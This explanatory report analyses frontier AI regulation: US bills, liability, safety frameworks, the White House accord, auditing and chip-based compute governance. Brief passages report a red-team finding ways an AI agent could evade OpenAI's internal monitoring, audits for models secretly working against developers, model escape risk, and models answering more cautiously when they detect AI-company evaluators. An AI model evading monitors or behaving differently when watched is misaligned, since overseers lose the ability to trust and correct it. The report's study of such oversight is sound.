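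The FRONTIER Act grew out of a long draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. They introduced the bill seven weeks later, on 23 July, with four colleagues from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress. Trahan revised the bill in November. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

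All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on most other points, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) show in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is approval needed before release? | No, but the government can block a dangerous model | Yes | The model must meet standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
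| Who sets the level of safety? | No binding federal standard | The regulator, when it grants approval | The government, through standards |
| Who tests? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, through reports and emergency orders (July version) | The approval rule applies to release | Yes, through tests before internal deployment |
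| Can it limit the pace of progress? | Not directly | Not directly | Yes |

The July version of FRONTIER shows how much detail a working statute needs. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for larger developers. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with $10 billion of such spending and revenue above $5 billion, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one.

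Under the July version of the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could permit a great deal. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of killing a million people, an expected loss of 10,000 lives. At the roughly $13 million per life that US transport regulators use, that loss is valued at $130 billion. A developer that expected the model to add $200 billion to the economy could argue that its precautions are acceptable. Few of the people who would bear the risk would agree, so how the regulator interprets this definition might matter more than the rest of the bill.

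State attorneys general could join in enforcing FRONTIER and seek the daily fines themselves, so a president who disliked the Act could not stop enforcement just by leaving federal posts empty. The July version had a serious drawback for safety campaigners, because it would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

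FRONTIER may have lost its Republican lead, Obernolte, by dropping that provision. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that he had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws, which the new version no longer does. He isn't formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE is now the only one of the three bills with a sponsor from each party. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes SAFE as a minimum that states can build on.

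SAFE's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. For example, CAISI might tell a company not to increase its training compute more than threefold in a year, or not to let AI systems design a new model without people reviewing each step. If AI that improves itself is a main route to catastrophe, this provision addresses the cause more directly than a test at release. It would also be the hardest provision to enforce, because there is no agreed measure of how fast capabilities are growing. Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months.

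A federal law could also leave the government with less power than it has now. FRONTIER's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they might under current law. This is fairer to companies, because an emergency order comes with written reasons, a hearing and a right to appeal in court, but officials would have no substitute if the emergency power were badly drafted. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

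### Models that never leave the company

A model can be dangerous before its release. Thieves can steal it, its developers can use it on their own code and security, and it can help build a more capable successor. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test. A rule that applies only from release doesn't address these risks, and a strict one may even encourage a company to keep its best model internal.

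The EU's Act applies to models that a developer puts on the EU market, and its preamble excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Code does cover the development of a model that a company intends to sell, including the risk that the model escapes. A model built only to speed up a company's own research would probably fall outside the rules, although the company might have to argue that the research was not essential to its products.

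California comes closer to covering internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from it, normally every three months. The state can learn about a worrying internal model this way, but it can't order the company to stop using the model. FRONTIER's July version adds that power. Its emergency orders can suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release.

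SAFE goes furthest, with government tests before a company deploys a model internally. Even these tests might have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because a model can be dangerous while it is being tested. Representative Suhas Subramanyam has pushed for FRONTIER to include rules on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules seem a sensible addition to any law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities.

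Revenue thresholds can also miss companies that spend heavily on AI but earn little. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on the June draft, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded company that aims to build extremely capable AI and had no revenue. FRONTIER's July version has the same problem. A company could spend $5 billion and train the most powerful model in the world, but without $50 million in revenue it would not count as a large developer. It would have to report critical safety incidents to the government and would be subject to emergency orders, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. A threshold based on spending alone would fix this.

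A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, and let it ask developers for internal data. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill would not impose any limits, but it would be hard for a government to set a sensible limit on self-improvement without knowing how much is happening.

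### What liability adds

Liability has an advantage over all these rules, because the government doesn't have to know in advance which precautions work. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to find effective precautions itself. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could presumably claim its losses from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI's test environment fell below an official standard. An earlier Senate bill, which Faegre Drinker describes, would have classed AI systems as products and let individuals as well as attorneys general sue. In the EU, new product liability rules that expressly cover software apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

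Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because no company could pay the full damages, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. If each life is valued at $13 million, a million deaths amount to a loss of $13 trillion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth $13 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company, so a company weighing only its own losses would not take it.

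Compulsory insurance might help, because insurers would charge careless developers more, but insurers can go bankrupt too. So liability is a good way to prevent moderately large accidents, which are worth preventing partly because some of them share causes with larger ones. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm as the backstop for the other duties and as the hardest part of its framework to define. Liability would work best if companies could not escape it just by showing that they had completed the required paperwork.

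### Compliance and reduced risk

There is some evidence that companies comply. Most of the main developers signed the EU's Code, and published frameworks let outsiders such as the Midas Project check whether a company does what it said it would. Much of the other evidence is confidential, including companies' answers to the AI Office and the incident reports that California receives.

Compliance is also a poor guide to what a law has changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, well before any of these laws required one, so SB 53 was not the reason they published them. It is more likely to affect companies that would otherwise have published nothing, and companies that would have quietly dropped their commitments when competition increased. The second effect could be important, but it is almost impossible to observe because it consists of commitments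 that companies would have dropped without the law.

The absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence that regulation works. Suppose the risk is 1% a year and a law halves it. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 97.5% with the law and 95% without it. These chances are too close for five quiet years to show whether the law worked, and the EU has had its powers for only four months.

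A better test would be whether a law changed companies' decisions, such as by leading one to delay a release after a compulsory assessment or add a safeguard because a regulator objected. In the clearest public example in the United States, Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to take steps against misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, but because of export controls, not a law on frontier AI. The safeguards changed, but nobody has published an estimate of how much safer they made the model.

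The Delphi panel expected sensible measures by companies and governments together to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 44%. Suppose a law covers developers responsible for 80% of that risk, and 90% of them comply, weighted by the risk they pose. To achieve the same reduction by itself, the law would have to remove 61% of the risk from those who comply (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.61 ≈ 0.44). Requiring developers to publish a framework seems very unlikely to do that, but requiring tests might, if the tests are good and someone has the power to block a model and is willing to use it.

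From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of the incidents that developers report. It will be the first official count of such incidents in the United States, but it will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that models are getting more dangerous or that companies are reporting more honestly, and a count of zero might only mean that nobody has been hurt.

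## Do standards, audits and company commitments hold companies to anything?

Standards, audits and company commitments have constrained AI companies in some ways, but have not held them to their most burdensome promises. The leading companies have published safety frameworks, tested their models and fixed faults that outsiders found. But by mid-2026 four of them had weakened or dropped pledges to stop if a model became too dangerous. Six companies have now promised the White House to hire outside auditors. They will choose and pay those auditors themselves, which experience in other industries suggests matters a great deal.

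### How a standard gains force

A technical standard gains force when someone with power over a company uses it. Legislatures can cite it in a law. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission asks standards bodies to write "harmonised" standards, and regulators must presume that a company following one complies with the matching requirements of the Act. Large customers can refuse to buy from a company that isn't certified to a standard, and insurers can charge it more. In the 1890s, American fire insurers funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had insured.

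A court may also look to standards when it decides whether a company took reasonable care, though following common practice isn't always enough. In 1928 two tugs each lost a barge in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio to receive weather warnings, and few other tugs had one. An American appeal court still held the tugs' owner liable in 1932. So an AI company that met a weak industry standard could lose in court if a judge thought it had skipped a cheap and obvious precaution.

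The main AI standards mostly address risks other than catastrophe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank might use it to decide who is responsible for a lending model, work out whom the model could harm, measure its errors and fix the worst ones. The framework advises developers to halt when catastrophic risks are present, but it gives no threshold for recognising them. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI is more relevant, because the 12 risks it lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The supplement also has some legal force in Texas, where a company that finds its own violation of the state's AI law has a defence if it has substantially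 followed the supplement.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, goes further in one respect, because a company can pay an accredited certifier to check that it complies. But the certifier checks the company's management system (its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews), not how dangerous its models are. A developer could consider the risk that its model helps someone make a virus, judge it acceptable, record the decision and keep its certificate.

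The European harmonised standards were originally due in April 2025, and their lateness was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses. The delay matters less for catastrophic risk because the Code of Practice, rather than these standards, covers the most capable general-purpose models.

A standard for frontier models may instead come from the companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. That authority has real power because the law makes brokers join and a federal regulator supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI company could leave when the rules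 became expensive.

### How a safety framework works

Companies' own safety frameworks deal with catastrophic risk much more directly. Most of them consist of if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as protocols that trigger a response when a model reaches a set capability threshold. The procedure in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is fairly typical:

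1. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones.
2. Staff test each model and report whether it has crossed a threshold.
3. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well.
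4. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company concluded on 1 September 2026 that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This conclusion triggered stronger safeguards. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, a substantial burden for a company short of chips.

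But Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework just as Astra approached its highest threshold. The rewrite followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it may well make the framework stricter. Even so, OpenAI could change the rules for its most dangerous model without asking anyone outside the company.

Even a company that means to keep its rules may not know when they apply. In explaining why it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

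### Which commitments changed

The leading companies revised their frameworks several times in 2025 and 2026, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | Company | What became weaker | What became stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion left the framework, and OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Separate reports on whether safeguards work |
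| May 2025 | Anthropic | The next security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | – | More detail on how it assesses risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | The pledge to pause went, and protection of model weights from hostile states became a recommendation to the whole industry | Regular reports on overall risk and a public list of safety goals |
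| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | – | Earlier tracking of risks and better security against misuse |

The OpenAI change was less serious than news reports suggest. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with safeguards. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the two rules are closer than they sound. The clause about competitors is more worrying. To relax its requirements under that clause, OpenAI must publicly admit that it is doing so, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. If every company had such a clause, they could still all weaken their requirements in small steps, each responding to the others.

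Anthropic made the biggest retreat. Its original 2023 policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and many people took this as a promise to pause. The company now argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe a second reason for the change. If a model crossed a threshold, the company could be forced to stop, so its staff had an incentive to conclude that none had. A strict promise can therefore make risk assessments less honest, at least when the company does them itself.

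Williams and Freund also point out that a footnote in the old pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They doubt the company would ever have paused, and on balance prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. This seems right but incomplete. The pledge made it embarrassing to release an inadequately protected model, and an admission in a report that the risk is too high will probably attract much less attention than a pause would have.

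Smaller episodes also show how weak a self-imposed rule can be. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company once completed its safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The delay was harmless and the reason is plausible, but a company can't extend a legal deadline it has missed by changing the law itself. Anthropic also introduced the exemption for sophisticated insiders in the same month that it first had to meet the security standard to which the exemption applies.

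Meta and Google DeepMind also weakened their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A company can still pause without such a pledge. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after the Hugging Face break-in, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But that pause followed an accident, and thresholds are meant to make a company act before one happens.

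### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four commitments. Each company should have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

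The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
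|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders will soon know whether the companies have met these deadlines. But hiring an auditor is easier than completing an audit, and there is no deadline for completing one. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they have to produce the standards that the auditors would presumably check. Each company writes its own standards, so one with low standards could pass an honest audit.

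The accord will probably have the most effect on companies that now do the least about safety. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so forming one would be real progress. Anthropic had such a team and had committed to some outside reviews, so it may have to change little.

Avani Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI audits, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the auditors. Her firm would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the problem is real. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model.

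OpenAI's first contracts, announced on 16 November, give some idea of what outside checks will involve. They are with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

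This is much better than an audit in which the company controls the final report. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The rule about conversations could be a serious limitation. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

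### Have companies kept earlier promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept the promises they made to President Biden's White House, most of them in 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

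Scores were worst for protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of such protection, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. But this secrecy can't explain most of the missing points, because only three of the 30 indicators concern weights. If every company had full marks on those three, the overall average would rise only to about 61%.

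In May 2024, 20 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Eight of the 20 had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That 40% failure rate is poor, because publishing a document is about the easiest promise a company can keep. The promise not to develop or deploy such models is hard to reconcile with the later retreat from pausing.

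*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Some low scores are natural in such a young field, and the study measures what companies wrote rather than what they did. A company might be more careful than its framework requires, but outsiders can't hold it to precautions it never promised to take.

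Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google appeared to provide a full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro only months after releasing the model, and that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 because it said the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI's argument may have been fair, but a company that decides which models its promise covers can avoid breaking it by leaving a model out.

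The AI Safety Index covers what companies do as well as what they promise. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. "Existential safety" means a company's plans and research for keeping extremely capable AI under control.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
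|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grades are opinions from people who are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objects that the approach penalises open-weight models. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves, since a harsh reviewer is usually harsh on every company. It also roughly matches Stelling and colleagues' result, which also puts Anthropic first.

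None of these studies can show how much the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI might have done most of what earned it 83% without making the White House commitments. Anthropic gives one specific example of a promise changing what it did. To comply with its own policy, it built increasingly accurate filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Some other companies then built similar filters. This is Anthropic's own account, but the filters exist and address one of the main routes to catastrophe.

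### What outside testing has changed

Government institutes have found faults that companies then fixed. In 2025 the US institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who exploited both flaws and also tricked the model could have taken control of the session and impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws after its release. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in the same period and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to changes.

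These were repairs to particular faults rather than decisions about whether to release a model. They are useful, but finding a dozen ways round a safeguard doesn't show that there are no others. The institutes also depended on the companies for access, so a company that expected embarrassing results could have kept them out.

The best recent example of a deeper change comes from a non-profit. In 2026 two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI did not monitor any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as Astra. The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI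 a strong reason to do this anyway, so the testers may deserve only part of the credit.

Models can also behave differently for testers. Transluce gave models the same tasks but told them they were talking to different kinds of people. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously when told the person worked at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised whom they were talking to, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so an auditor may not notice when it happens.

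### Who should pay the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

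The AI auditors METR and Apollo care more about their reputations for honesty than a small engineering firm in Gujarat might, and they publish some of their findings. But the Gujarat auditors gave false readings even though pollution is easy to measure. Whether a frontier model is safe enough is largely a matter of judgement, which makes leniency easier to excuse and harder to detect. Auditors who work among a company's staff may also come to like them, a danger that the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls "cultural capture".

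American accounting went through something similar. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then restricted the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit, put independent board committees in charge of hiring auditors, and set up a public body to inspect auditors' work. The White House accord includes the board committee but not the other two reforms.

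Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that somebody has to work out what a good rule looks like before a legislature can require it. The order of events supports them, since Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, about two years before California passed a law requiring one. But such laws have the same weaknesses as the voluntary frameworks, because they still let each company set most of its own thresholds. Companies have also begun to separate their legal duties from their other promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that applies the relevant parts to legal requirements in California and the EU. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may well be impossible to enforce.

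Both sides can be right, because what an audit checks and who pays for it are separate choices. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the current median. A law could require that much and still ask only for things that at least one company has already promised. It could also fund audits through a levy on developers and have a public body assign the auditors, as in Gujarat. In a letter published by ARI (2026), twenty advocacy groups asked the Senate in September for mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

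Having the government assign evaluators carries a political risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. A hostile administration could leave the most capable ones off its list, and few qualified people are available to replace them.

An audit reduces risk only if the auditor finds a fault and reports it, and the company then fixes it. Suppose an auditor can find 60% of a model's dangerous faults and the company fixes half of those reported. The audit then removes 30% of the faults if the auditor reports everything it finds, but only 15% if the auditor leaves out half to keep the client happy. A law requiring the company to fix every reported fault would raise the 30% to 60%.

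## How does compute governance work, and what have chip controls shown?

Chips are the part of AI that governments can most easily find, count and withhold. The main test of governing AI through chips is the US effort to keep advanced ones out of China, which began in October 2022. China now has far less computing power than the United States, but its best public models are only a few months behind, probably in part because Chinese companies have smuggled American chips or rented them abroad. The controls may give American developers more time to be careful, but they lower the risk of catastrophe only if developers use that time to make AI safer.

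### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Developers need algorithms, data and compute to make a model. Once an algorithm or a dataset is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and nobody can get the copies back. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for governing compute. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. Only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the largest size class in 2023. Chips are also excludable, because whoever has them can disconnect a user and two people can't use the same computing power at the same time. They are easy to count and have known speeds, so an official can estimate what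 a given number of them could do.

The supply chain is also very concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knew how to build. Nvidia, an American company, designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. A few governments could therefore restrict almost the whole supply by regulating a few firms.

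Sastry and colleagues also argue that rules on how people use AI can't by themselves prevent the worst harms. Running a finished model takes so little hardware that nobody can find every copy, especially if the weights have been stolen or published. A model is much easier to find during training.

Governments could abuse this power by favouring their friends when they decide who gets chips, or by learning companies' secrets when they monitor what chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small amounts of compute and using these controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. That would protect most ordinary users, but it would do little to stop a government from using its control of the largest data centres to gather power for itself.

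### How many chips a frontier model takes

A short formula gives the approximate compute for training a model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

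6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only that fraction counts.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs so much hardware and electricity that it would be hard to do without a chip supplier or an electricity company noticing. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. At that rate it does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 29,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, they use about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million.

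### What governments can do with chips

The mildest measure is a reporting threshold, which requires developers to tell the government about large training runs. Officials can check these reports against the number of chips a developer has. A company with 100,000 of the chips above could do 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so if it reports no run above 10²⁶ FLOP, officials have reason to ask how it used them. There may well be an innocent explanation, since serving millions of customers also takes many chips.

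Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which know who is paying, for how many chips and for how long, without looking at the customer's data. A government can require providers to verify the identity of anyone who rents enough chips for a large training run. Customers could rent through a shell company, so the provider would have to find out who owns it. Customers could also split the work between several providers, but chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, and slow connections between sites would leave the chips idle much of the time.

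Export controls stop some buyers from getting chips, but officials also need to know whether chips sold to other buyers stay where those buyers said they would. One way to check is to time how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may just be busy. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from a different machine.

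Sastry and colleagues discuss mechanisms that would go further, such as an international registry of chips, limits on how many chips can connect to one another at high speed, and chips that officials can disable remotely. The limit on connections is appealing because it would stop anyone from combining tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, while a hospital or university could still use a small group of them normally. Another proposal would require several parties to agree before a risky training run could start. Some of these tools could also be used to check compliance with international agreements.

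Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that some of their proposals still needed fundamental research. A working mechanism would still not cover the millions of chips already in use without it. Remote disabling is also a security risk, because an attacker who took over the system could switch off computers at hospitals and banks as well as at AI companies. Foreign buyers who fear an American off switch also have good reason to buy chips elsewhere.

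### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

A compute threshold is useful only if models above it tend to be more dangerous than models below it, and this link is getting weaker, partly because algorithms are improving. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much. V3 did about as well as Llama on standard tests, but only Llama was above the EU's threshold.

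If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year, an ability that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP will need only about 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. A legislature could keep lowering the compute threshold, but the threshold would then cover more and more harmless models.

Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies on the same problem. This compute is used after training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

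Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, is a third problem. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens of a larger model's output takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, though the smaller model may pick up many of the larger one's abilities. A law could also count the compute used to produce those answers, but a regulator would have to find out where they came from.

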